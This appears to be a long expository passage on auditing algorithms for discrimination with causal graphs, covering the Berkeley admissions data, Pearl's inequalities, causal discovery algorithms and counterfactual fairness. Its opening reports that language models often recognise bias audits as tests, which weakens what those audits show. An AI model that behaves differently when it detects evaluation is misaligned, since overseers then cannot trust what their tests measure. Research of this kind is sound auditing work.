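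Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false effect. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring requests, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. But they had not held the other inputs fixed, because the two groups of names were attached to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

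Another difficulty is that models can often detect when they are being tested. When candidates had identical résumés but different names, the models always ranked them equally, and in 89% of cases they later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did so in only 2% of cases when the résumés also varied in quality, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on the varied résumés. Real applicants rarely have identical résumés, so equal rankings in the identical-résumé test are weak evidence of how a model would rank them.

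The result can also depend on which cue signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, and the measured bias varied in both size and direction. The paper also cites research that found models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A model could therefore pass an audit that varies only names and still treat applicants differently because of how they write.

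## Evidence from records of past decisions

Auditors often have records of past decisions but cannot run the program or reconvene the committee that made them. To decide whether an arrow runs from a protected attribute to the output, they have to compare people who differ in that attribute but match on everything else the decision might depend on.

The auditor first lists the variables that might have influenced the decision. The list has to exclude anything that happened afterwards, because holding a consequence of the decision fixed can create a dependence or hide one. The auditor then tests whether the decision is independent of the attribute given the listed variables. If it isn't, a graph without an arrow from the attribute to the decision would violate the Markov condition, so the arrow stays. If it is, minimality removes the arrow.

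Both conclusions depend on which variables are listed. In the earlier bank example, an auditor who left out employment would draw an arrow from ethnic group to approval that actually represents influence through employment. The test also assumes causal sufficiency, so a hidden common cause can make its result wrong even when the list looks complete.

### When a test finds no difference

A test can miss a real difference between groups when there are too few records, so failing to find a difference doesn't by itself show that there is none. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and employment, a bank approves 70% of one ethnic group and 65% of another. With records for 100 people from each group, the standard error of the gap is 6.6 percentage points, and a test at the usual 5% level will detect the gap only about 12% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor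 needs nearly 1,400 people from each group.

A confidence interval is more informative than a result of "not significant". If the records show 70% approval in both groups, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±13 points with 100 people per group and ±1.3 points with 10,000. Only the larger sample gives a good reason to think that any gap is small. No sample can show that the gap is exactly zero, as minimality strictly requires for removing the arrow.

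Adding variables to the list leaves fewer applicants to compare in each category. Ten yes-or-no variables create 1,024 categories, so 10,000 applicants average fewer than ten per category. The auditor has to balance the risk of omitting a relevant variable against the risk of missing a real difference.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The most famous records in this field come from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, its graduate school admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published an analysis of whether the university had discriminated against women.

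Individual departments made the decisions, so the useful comparison is between men and women who applied to the same department. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes a widely used dataset on the six largest departments, which together admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants. The last column of the table gives the women's admission rate minus the men's, with a 95% margin of error.

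| Department | Men who applied | Admitted | Women who applied | Admitted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 ± 8 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 ± 19 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 ± 6 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 ± 7 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 ± 8 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 ± 4 |

Women did worse overall because of where they applied. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within most or all subgroups.

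In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) remove the effect of applicants' choice of department by averaging the departments' admission rates with the same weights for both sexes. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Department A accounts for the whole difference, since both averages are about 33% without it.

The standard graph of the case is sex → department → admission. It has no arrow from sex to admission, so it implies that admission is independent of sex given department. The data from five of the six departments are consistent with this, although department B had so few female applicants that its data provide only weak evidence. The data from department A are not, because the gap between men's and women's admission rates there is about five standard errors from zero. If the dataset includes every common cause, the Markov condition requires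 an arrow from sex to admission, and the direct influence in department A favoured women.

Bickel and colleagues compared 85 departments and found a significant bias against women in four and against men in six. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 85 tests at the 5% level. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Whether women's choice of department excuses the overall gap is a separate, moral question.

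### A common cause of department and admission

The statistician William Kruskal objected that this analysis could go wrong if something else, such as an applicant's state of residence, affected both where people applied and whether they got in. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) take up this objection in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* and say that later work on fairness had largely ignored it. They add that technical skills needed in a particular department could have the same effect.

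With skills as the hidden cause, the graph contains the path

sex → department ← skills → admission.

Department is a collider on this path, so comparing people within a department opens the path. Sex can then predict admission even if no committee considered it.

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a college where this happens. Its two departments admit all qualified applicants and nobody else, and half the applicants of each sex are qualified. The table scales the example to 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

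| | Admitted to department 1 | Admitted to department 2 | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Men | 100 of 100 (100%) | 400 of 900 (44%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

All the men who applied to department 1 were qualified, and department 2 attracted a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women. Women therefore had a lower admission rate in both departments, so an auditor without data on qualifications would wrongly conclude that sex directly influences admission.

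A hidden cause can also conceal discrimination. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong male applicants and 40% of weaker ones, but only 70% of strong female applicants and 30% of weaker ones. If half the male applicants are strong, the department admits 60% of men. If weaker women are reluctant to apply, so that three quarters of the female applicants are strong, it also admits 60% of women (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). The overall rates match even though a woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than that of an equally strong man.

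The Berkeley figures are consistent with both readings. Department A may have favoured women, or the few women who applied there may have been unusually well qualified. The similar rates in the other departments may reflect equal treatment, or a bias that differences between the applicants happened to offset.

### Pearl's inequalities

Bhadane and colleagues looked for a test that would still work with a hidden cause of this kind. They noticed that if sex has no direct influence on admission, the graph has a form that economists and statisticians know well. Sex is then an *instrumental variable*: it affects department, has no effect on admission except through department, and shares no hidden cause with either. Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that data from such a graph must satisfy certain inequalities. For every department d,

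P(applied to d and admitted | woman) + P(applied to d and rejected | man) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with "woman" and "man" exchanged.

To see why, suppose sex has no direct influence on admission. Then whether someone would get into department d if they applied there doesn't depend on their sex. Let q be the share of all applicants who would get into d if they applied there. This share is the same among men and women, because sex is unrelated to the hidden cause. The women who applied to d and got in make up at most q of all female applicants, and the men who applied to d and were rejected make up at most 1 − q of all male applicants. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

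A violation would be strong evidence that sex directly influences admission. If 90% of each sex applied to one department, and it admitted 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, then 72% of all men would have applied there and been admitted, while 72% of all women would have applied there and been rejected. These proportions add up to 1.44, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no hidden common cause of department and admission could explain the difference without a direct influence of sex.

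This inference relies on the assumptions that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission and that there is no selection bias. Bhadane and colleagues make both. Selection bias could arise if, for example, sex and ability both affected who applied to Berkeley.

They considered three versions of the hypothesis that sex has no direct influence:

- The graph has no arrow from sex to admission.
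- If one set an applicant's department from outside, setting their sex would make no difference to their probability of admission.
- If one set an applicant's department from outside, setting their sex would never change the result for that individual.

The versions about the arrow and about individuals are equivalent, but the version about probabilities is weaker. Bhadane and colleagues show this with an admission rule that takes the exclusive or of sex, department and a coin flip. Every applicant has a 50% chance of admission regardless of sex or department, yet changing anyone's sex would reverse their result. In a graph that omits the coin, minimality would remove the arrow from sex to admission, although Bhadane and colleagues' definition of a parent requires it.

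Records cannot be used to distinguish the three versions. Bhadane and colleagues prove that each one allows exactly the distributions that satisfy Pearl's inequalities. If there is no hidden common cause, the test for all three is instead whether sex and admission are independent given department.

They then tested the inequalities on the six largest departments. They started from a prior that treated all possible tables of probabilities as equally likely, updated it with the Berkeley data, and drew a million tables from the result, all of which satisfied the inequalities. The 95% confidence interval for the probability that the inequalities hold runs from 0.999996 to 1, and its lower limit stayed the same under a wide range of other priors. A conventional significance test did not reject the inequalities either.

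Bhadane and colleagues also prove that, with two sexes, two possible results and any finite number of departments, a model without the arrow can reproduce any data that satisfy the inequalities. A model with the arrow can reproduce the same data, so they conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these records.

The inequalities were certain to hold, given where people applied. A violation requires a department whose share of the men's applications and share of the women's add up to more than 1. Department C comes closest, with 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44. The other departments' sums would have been lower still, so Berkeley could have rejected every woman and still satisfied the inequalities.

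If there may be a hidden cause, we can learn little from the data about the direct effect of sex on admission to a particular department. Bhadane and colleagues take a formula from earlier work that gives the range of possible effects. In department A, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chance of admission by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. Extreme values would require a very powerful hidden cause, though, and evidence about applicants' grades or test scores could make them implausible.

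Bhadane and colleagues found the same contrast in records of 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women. The gap persists within academic fields, so the data imply a direct influence of sex if no hidden cause affects both field and award. If there may be such a cause, the inequalities hold and the question is again undecidable. Here too, the test had almost no power, because the distinction is so rare that a violation would have required at least 93% of the women or of the men to be in a single field.

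### Testing fairness without a graph

Salimi and colleagues offer a test for auditors who know little about how the other variables affect one another. The auditor labels some variables *admissible*, meaning that the protected attribute may legitimately influence the output through them. The auditor then finds the output's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of variables given which the output is independent of all the others. If every variable in the boundary is admissible, the classifier passes.

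In the bank's original records, the Markov boundary of approval is employment alone, so the bank passes if the user considers employment admissible. With the 0.16 adjustment for one group, the boundary also contains ethnic group, and the bank fails. Because the decision comes last, its boundary is the same set of parents that the time-order theorem would give.

Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier that passes is *justifiably fair*, meaning that if someone set all the admissible variables from outside, with or without any others, changing the protected attribute would not change the probabilities of the outputs. The proof does not assume faithfulness, and the auditor does not need to know the direction of the arrows between, say, education and employment.

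One can also apply the test before training a classifier. If the outcomes in the training data are independent of the inadmissible inputs given the admissible ones, any classifier that closely reproduces the probabilities in those data will be justifiably fair. *Capuchin* uses this result to "repair" training data by adding and deleting records until the independence holds.

The auditor doesn't need to know the causal graph, but the proof still assumes that some causal graph on the recorded variables satisfies the Markov condition. A hidden common cause can therefore produce a false certificate. If every department penalised women in the way described above, and stronger female applicants always offset the penalty, the boundary would contain only department. A user who considered department admissible would then wrongly certify the college.

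The Markov boundary must also be unique. In the earlier example of a bank whose database copied sex into a title code, either field alone is a Markov boundary. An auditor who chose the title code and considered it admissible would pass a program that uses sex directly.

A classifier can fail the test and still be fair, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the college with two departments, suppose the records include qualifications but the user has labelled only department as admissible. The boundary consists of qualifications, so the college fails, even though sex has no influence on its decisions. The boundary includes everything that helps predict the output, whether or not the protected attribute affects it.

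Salimi and colleagues also give a condition based on the graph: a classifier is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the output passes through an admissible variable. The college meets this condition. However, the auditor needs to know the graph to apply it. A classifier that violates the condition is guaranteed to be unfair only if faithfulness holds.

### Two explanations of the same records

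In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove a more general limit on *observational criteria*, which are rules that depend only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the true outcome and the output. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are examples. No such criterion can determine in general whether the protected attribute influences the output by a route that avoids the variables one considers legitimate. A direct influence is one such route.

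The proof uses two scenarios from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In both, group A is −1 for half the population and +1 for the other half, and Y is +1 for people who repay a loan and −1 for people who don't. The records also contain two numerical features, W and F, which always satisfy W = A + F.

In the income scenario, W is a person's income. Group affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment:

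P(Y=1 | W) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2W)).

The best score for predicting repayment is therefore W. Group influences the score only through income, and F is just income minus A.

In the profiling scenario, group affects repayment directly. The repayment rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−2A)), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. The person's financial record, F, equals Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The best score is now A + F, the financial record plus a bonus or penalty for group, and W equals this sum.

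Hardt and colleagues choose the incomes in the income scenario to make the records match. Within each group, income comes from a bell curve centred on A + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2A)), and otherwise from one centred on A − 1. W has the same distribution in the profiling scenario because it equals A + Y plus noise there.

The chance of repayment also matches. In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment given A alone are e^(2A), and learning the financial record F multiplies them by e^(2F). This gives e^(2(A+F)), or e^(2W), the same odds as in the income scenario. Every combination of A, Y, W, F and the score therefore has the same probability in both scenarios, so any observational criterion must give the same result for both. But the income scenario's graph contains A → W → score, while the profiling scenario's graph contains A → score ← F.

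This seems to contradict the theorem that time order identifies a unique graph. Neither scenario has a hidden common cause, and both graphs satisfy the Markov condition and minimality. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the two graphs imply different independences, so the distribution can't be faithful to both. But the time-order theorem doesn't require faithfulness.

The missing premise is positivity, which fails because W always equals A + F, so no two people can have the same W and F but belong to different groups. The score is independent of everything else given either W alone or A and F together, so it has two possible minimal sets of parents. Observational criteria also ignore time order, which differs between the two scenarios. Income comes before repayment in one, and repayment comes before W in the other. But knowing the order would not reveal which inputs the program reads,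 since the score comes last in both.

As with the bank's sex and title fields, we could tell whether the program computes W or A + F only from the scores of people for whom the two differed, even slightly.

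## Evidence from algorithms that learn the graph

To test a single arrow, an auditor has to decide which variables to hold fixed, which requires some idea of how the variables affect one another. Causal discovery algorithms instead try to infer the whole graph from the records. Researchers can check these algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph because they wrote it. Nobody knows the true graph for real data, so researchers can only compare a learned graph with other graphs or with common sense.

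### The PC algorithm

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose a bank records ethnic group, income, debt and approval. Ethnic group affects income, income and debt both affect approval, and there are no other influences. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and then works in stages:

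1. It tests each pair with nothing held fixed, and deletes the link between any two variables that are independent. This removes the links from debt to ethnic group and to income.
2. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. Ethnic group and approval are independent given income, so their link goes too.
3. It looks for colliders. Income and debt both have a link to approval but none to each other, and they were independent without approval being fixed. Approval must therefore be a collider, with both arrows pointing into it. Income is not a collider, because ethnic group and approval became independent only when income was fixed.

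The result is

ethnic group — income → approval ← debt.

In larger graphs, PC also directs any link whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Here neither direction of the remaining link would do so, so PC leaves it undirected. More data would not help, because the graph with an arrow from ethnic group to income implies the same independences as the graph with that arrow reversed. Such graphs are called *Markov equivalent*.

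Approval is a descendant of ethnic group in one graph but not in the other. Suppose the groups' approval rates are 60% and 50%, as in the first lending example. If ethnic group affects income, the whole ten-point gap is an indirect influence. If income affected ethnic group, income would be a common cause of ethnic group and approval, and ethnic group would have no influence on approval.

Equivalent graphs always have the same links and differ only in the directions of some of them. Neither graph of this bank has a link between ethnic group and approval, so neither shows direct influence. If there were such a link, it would have to point to approval, because the decision came last. For a classifier, the ambiguity is therefore mainly about indirect influence.

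Most comparisons include two related algorithms, GES and FCI. GES searches for the graphs with the best score, where the score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. Like PC, it returns a set of equivalent graphs. FCI starts like PC but allows for hidden common causes, so some of its links mean only that one variable may affect another or that the two may share a cause.

### Classifiers with equalised approval rates

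PC deletes the link between two variables as soon as it finds them independent in one test. This is safe if the distribution is faithful to the true graph, but it was not faithful in the case of the bank that added 0.16 to one group's probability of approval. Both groups ended up with the same approval rate, so PC would delete the link between ethnic group and approval in its first round. It would never compare the groups among people with the same employment status, where their approval rates differ by 16 percentage points.

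PC would then draw the false collider graph described earlier, in which the bank's decision affects employment. Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Causal Discovery for Fairness* that this happens whenever a direct and an indirect effect cancel exactly. Telling the algorithm that employment came before the decision would reverse the arrow between them but would not restore the deleted link between ethnic group and the decision.

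### Assuming a form for the equations

Some methods can direct every link because they assume more about how the variables depend on one another. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus an independent error, and that the errors do not follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

For example, suppose B causes C through the equation C = B + e, where B and e are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best linear prediction of C from B is B, and the error, e, is independent of B. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of B from C is C/2. The error is then zero when C is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when C is 0. Since the error depends on C, C cannot be the cause in a model of this kind. If B and e were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the method could not be used to identify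 the cause.

In a shorter paper with the same title as the 2022 study, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on 100,000 simulated records with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES found all seven links and correctly directed four. LiNGAM directed all seven correctly when the errors were uniformly distributed, but made several mistakes when they were normally distributed. Binkytė and colleagues could not use LiNGAM on their real data because it needs continuous variables, and race, sex and a yes-or-no decision are categorical.

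### Different algorithms, different conclusions

The real data included the COMPAS records from Broward County. Binkytė and colleagues used race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person reoffended within two years. Besides the data, they gave the algorithms only the order of the variables, with race, sex and age first, prior offences next and reoffending last. They ran PC, FCI, GES and also SBCN, which draws an arrow from one event to another if the first comes earlier and makes the second more probable.

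The table gives the estimated effects of race in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a worse result for non-white defendants.

| Algorithm | Arrow from race to reoffending? | Total effect | Effect through age or sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Yes | Up to 12.5 | −6.4 to 9.6 |
| FCI | Yes | 5.0 | 0 |
| GES | No | Up to 12.5 | Up to 8.4 |
| SBCN | No | Low, but above FCI's | 0 |

The algorithms disagreed about whether race had a direct influence. Even within PC's set of equivalent graphs, reversing the link between race and age changed the effect through age and sex from 9.6 points to −6.4. Binkytė and colleagues count this effect as discrimination, so the reversal changed which group appeared to face discrimination.

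They found similar problems in the Adult dataset, which holds census records on 32,561 people and whether each earned more than $50,000. Only SBCN drew an arrow from sex to income. Under PC and FCI, the effect of sex through age and marital status ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points, depending mostly on the direction of the link between sex and age.

A person's age does not cause their race or sex, and neither of those causes their age. The correlations between them probably come from who gets arrested, who answers a census, or differences in the age structure of the groups. PC and GES assume that there are no such hidden causes or selection effects, so they draw causal links that are false in either direction.

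The outcomes in both datasets are also versions of Y, not Ŷ, so an arrow from race to reoffending would not be evidence of whether the COMPAS tool used race. The study is good evidence that the choice of algorithm can change a conclusion about fairness, but it cannot show which algorithm was right.

### Looking only for the parents of the outcome

An auditor who cares only about direct discrimination does not need the whole graph. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, present an algorithm called LD3 that looks only for the parents of the outcome. It assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and makes two further assumptions:

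- The outcome has no descendants among the recorded variables.
- The records include all of the outcome's parents.

Other variables may have hidden common causes. A classifier's output usually meets the first requirement because it comes last. The second is harder to meet because it requires a complete list of the classifier's inputs.

LD3 first discards variables that cannot be parents of the outcome, such as those unrelated to both the protected attribute and the outcome. It then checks whether each remaining candidate still predicts the outcome with the attribute and the other candidates held fixed. Finally, it tests whether the attribute predicts the outcome among people who match on the parents it has found. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of variables, while for PC it can grow exponentially.

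LD3's final test is much like the test for minimality. For the bank with equalised approval rates, LD3 would identify employment as a parent, compare people with the same employment status and correctly find the 16-point gap. It would do so even though the general proof for LD3 assumes faithfulness, which fails in this case.

One could also skip the search and hold every other variable fixed. In a linear simulation by Maasch and colleagues, this made the variance of the estimated effect about eight to ten times as large as when only the parents were held fixed.

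In 90 random graphs with 5 to 500 variables, LD3 found every parent and made no false identifications. Maasch and colleagues supplied the correct answer to every independence test, so this result confirms the algorithm's logic but not its performance on real records. They also simulated between 250 and 1,000 records from a model of Tuscan grape production. LD3 generally did best of the seven methods they compared, though an earlier algorithm called LDP did about as well.

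For the COMPAS data, Maasch and colleagues used the tool's risk score, Ŷ, as the outcome. LD3, PC and another local method, LDECC, all found an arrow from race to the score in records of 6,150 defendants. Only LD3 identified juvenile delinquency, which the developer says the tool considers, as a parent of the score, and it did so at all three significance levels. When the outcome was actual reoffending, LD3 consistently found no significant direct effect of race, while the results of PC and LDECC changed with the settings.

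The arrow from race to the score could represent a factor that is missing from the records, since the developer mentions factors besides criminal history and delinquency. The arrow therefore does not prove that the tool received race as an input.

Maasch and colleagues also studied who received a liver transplant in the United States, using two datasets from different periods, each with more than 20,000 patients. LD3 found a direct influence of sex in both periods, and its list of parents included known allocation criteria such as age, region and a score for medical urgency. PC drew arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age, and took between 2,295 and 5,870 times as long as LD3. On COMPAS, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long as LD3 on average. LD3 is clearly faster, but the evidence for its accuracy on real data depends on how plausible its results look and how well they match the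 published criteria.

### Judging fairness from part of a graph

Other researchers accept that the graph will be incomplete and ask what they can still conclude about fairness. Much of this work concerns *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. A classifier satisfies this requirement if it uses only non-descendants of the attribute.

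*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sorts the variables into three kinds. A definite descendant of A is a descendant in every graph that remains possible, a definite non-descendant in none, and a possible descendant in some but not all. In the PC example, debt is a definite non-descendant of ethnic group, while income is a possible descendant.

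A variable can be a definite descendant of A even when no arrow definitely leaves A. Suppose ethnic group has undirected links to employment and to savings, which have no link to each other, and arrows run from both to approval. The two links cannot both point into ethnic group, because that would make it a collider and imply different independences. At least one must point away from it, so approval is a descendant of ethnic group whichever graph is correct. Zuo and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind for classifying variables without listing every possible graph.

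They tested the idea on simulated data. The table shows their averages for graphs with ten variables. Unfairness is the change in a person's prediction when their protected attribute changes.

| Variables the model uses | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
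| Definite non-descendants only | 0.000 | 1.137 |

Removing the protected attribute eliminated less than a third of the unfairness, and removing its descendants greatly increased the error. Zuo and colleagues derived the partial graphs from the true ones in this experiment, so no mistakes in learning the graph could affect the results.

Background knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If nothing else in the graph causes A, every link to A must point away from it. Zuo and colleagues prove that every other variable is then either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not, so one can select the fair inputs as if the whole graph were known. They applied this assumption to the grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. In the learned graph, the only descendants of sex were study time, going out and two measures of drinking. Leaving these and sex out of the model raised the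 prediction error only from 3.49 to 3.51. The measured unfairness was guaranteed to fall to zero, because the researchers used the same learned graph to work out what would change with a student's sex.

When a common cause is missing from the data, the rule can produce a false arrow, like the one from religion to age in the county without migration data. This can happen even though it seems safe to assume that nothing else in a dataset causes a person's race at birth. In the COMPAS data, the rule would select the graphs in which race affects age. It is reliable only if there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias, as Zuo and colleagues assume.

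### Keeping the descendants and limiting the harm

Discarding every descendant of the protected attribute can make a classifier much less accurate, so later methods keep these variables and limit their influence. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) add the prediction to a partial graph as a new variable, with arrows from all the others. They prove that this creates no new uncertainty about the existing links, then train the model with a penalty for the protected attribute's effect on the prediction.

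When a partial graph does not determine the size of the effect, one can calculate the largest and smallest values the graph allows. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CF-ICG, which uses only the part of the graph around the protected attribute. The method then adjusts the predictions to keep the worst-case unfairness below a chosen limit.

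Su and colleagues report bounds for four kinds of people in simulated data.

| True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| −0.055 | −0.098 | 0.188 |
| 0.211 | −0.023 | 0.232 |
| 0.146 | −0.102 | 0.197 |

The bounds contain the true effect every time, but in three of the four cases they also contain zero, so an auditor could not tell which group the classifier favoured. In the same set of simulations, models that used only definite non-descendants still had unfairness of 0.05 to 0.07. Su and colleagues used PC to learn the graphs, by default from 2,000 records, so mistakes in those graphs are a likely reason for the remaining unfairness.

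On the COMPAS data, CF-ICG reduced unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2%. But Su and colleagues did not know the true graph, so to measure unfairness they removed any learned arrows into race, chose one of the remaining possible graphs at random, and treated it as the true one. The result shows that the method works if the learned set of graphs contains the true graph, but whether it does is uncertain.

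### How stable is the learned graph?

Another approach is to learn the graph many times and see how much the answer varies. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, repeatedly draw random samples from the same records, learn graphs from each sample, and run the fairness audit on every graph. They measure disagreement among the graphs on a scale from 0, when all the graphs have the same arrows, to 1, when each arrow appears in half of them.

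In a simulation with three variables, restricting the algorithm to graphs in which the protected attribute comes first cut this measure of disagreement from 0.77 to 0.37. But when Valério and colleagues also forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the other variables, disagreement rose to 0.83. They report that the method finds well-known biases with high confidence on the COMPAS and Adult datasets. But the learning algorithm assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and if these assumptions are false, it could find the same wrong graph in every sample.

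*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a less detailed graph, whose nodes are clusters of variables instead of individual variables. It considers every possible set of parents for the protected attribute and penalises the worst-case unfairness. If nothing causes the attribute, there are no alternative sets to consider.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares an expert's causal graph with graphs that four algorithms learned from the records of 299 heart failure patients. Of the 27 links in the expert's graph, LiNGAM found ten, PC and FCI found seven each, and GES found six. Each algorithm also added between one and four links that the expert had not drawn.

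The estimated direct effect of sex on death was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under FCI's, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The records are therefore too few to show that the choice of graph changed the conclusion. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard for comparison. Nagesh and colleagues based it on one specialist's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which the algorithms do not allow.

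## Which variables the graph may contain

Every method of finding an arrow, from switching an input to running the PC algorithm, starts from a list of variables somebody chose. Woodward defines a direct cause relative to such a list, so adding a variable can turn a direct influence into an indirect one.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a common graph of hiring in which race affects the decision by two routes. Past discrimination can leave an applicant with fewer qualifications, which gives the path race → qualifications → hired. The employer may also identify the applicant's race and reject them because of it, which gives the arrow race → hired. But perhaps the employer learns the applicant's race from the name on the application. If we add the name to the graph, the path race → name → hired replaces the direct arrow,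 although the employer has done nothing differently.

Adding an intermediate variable to the graph can remove almost any direct arrow. If a bank's program reads an applicant's sex, computes a score and approves everyone above a threshold, adding the score to the graph gives sex → score → Ŷ, where Ŷ is the approval decision. The bank could then truthfully tell a regulator that its graph has no arrow from sex to approval.

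Weinberger cares whether race makes a difference by some route that avoids qualifications, not exactly where along that route the employer detects race. An auditor can apply the same principle to a program by including its input fields in the graph and leaving out anything the program computes from them.

### Coarse records

The graph can also include the right variable in too little detail. In one invented example, a bank's program uses three levels of employment and ignores ethnic group.

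| Employment | Approval rate | Share of group A=0 | Share of group A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Part-time | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Full-time | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Group makes no difference to approval once employment is known, so the minimal graph is A → X → Ŷ. Now suppose that the bank's records combine the two lower levels as "low". The approval rates among people with low employment are

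P(Ŷ=1 | low, A=0) = (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.40

P(Ŷ=1 | low, A=1) = (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.20.

Minimality therefore keeps an arrow from ethnic group to approval. The rates differ because most people with low employment in the first group work part-time, while most in the second have no job.

The coarse records also hide the indirect path. They show low employment for 40% of each group, so employment looks unrelated to group, and the minimal graph is A → Ŷ ← X. The bank approves 70% of one group and 62% of the other. With detailed records, the whole eight-point gap runs through employment, but with coarse records it all looks direct, and collecting more coarse records would not change this.

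Whether the new arrow is false depends on what it means to set someone's employment to "low". If an intervention gave everyone part-time work, the bank would approve 50% of both groups, and if it left everyone without a job, 10% of both. Group would make no difference in either case. But if the intervention gave each group its own existing mix of the two lower levels, the rates would be 40% and 20%, as in the records. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that to connect a causal model's predictions with real outcomes, one must determine which actions correspond to which interventions. Whichever action one chooses here, the arrow is not evidence that the program uses ethnic group.

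Coarse records can conceal a direct influence too. Suppose the bank adds 20 percentage points to the approval probability of everyone in group A=1 who lacks full-time work. Their approval rates become 30% without a job and 70% with part-time work, which average to

(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) / 0.4 = 0.40.

The two groups now have the same approval rate at each recorded level of employment, so minimality requires deleting the arrow even though the program treats the groups differently.

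Combining levels of a variable is harmless if the program treats them alike, or if both groups have the same mix of them. An auditor who cannot check either condition should ask for the data in the form the program receives.

Kinney (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesian Networks as Causal Models*, says that the Markov condition and minimality together allow us to read a graph's arrows as causal hypotheses, which may still be wrong. Kinney concludes that if an arrow does not represent a direct causal connection, either the graph omits a relevant variable or the probabilities are inaccurate. In the bank's case, the omitted variable is detailed employment. But an arrow can also be wrong because, contrary to a claim Kinney relies on, minimal graphs that fit the same distribution can link different pairs of variables. The bank's original records fitted both A → X → Ŷ and a minimal graph with an extra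 link between ethnic group and approval.

### Causes at several levels of detail

Coarse and detailed variables can lead to different arrows, which might suggest that only the most detailed graph shows real causes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *causal exclusion* argument applies similar reasoning to the mind. It implies that if mental properties are distinct from the physical properties they depend on, they have no effects of their own. Stern and Eva report in *Antireductionist Interventionism* (2020) that Gebharter has used the theory of causal Bayesian networks to support Kim's argument.

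The bank example shows why someone might expect these networks to favour the more detailed variable. Suppose one graph includes both the detailed and coarse versions of employment. Once we know that an applicant works part-time, learning that their employment is "low" adds nothing. Minimality therefore removes any arrow from the coarse version to approval, as if low employment had no influence.

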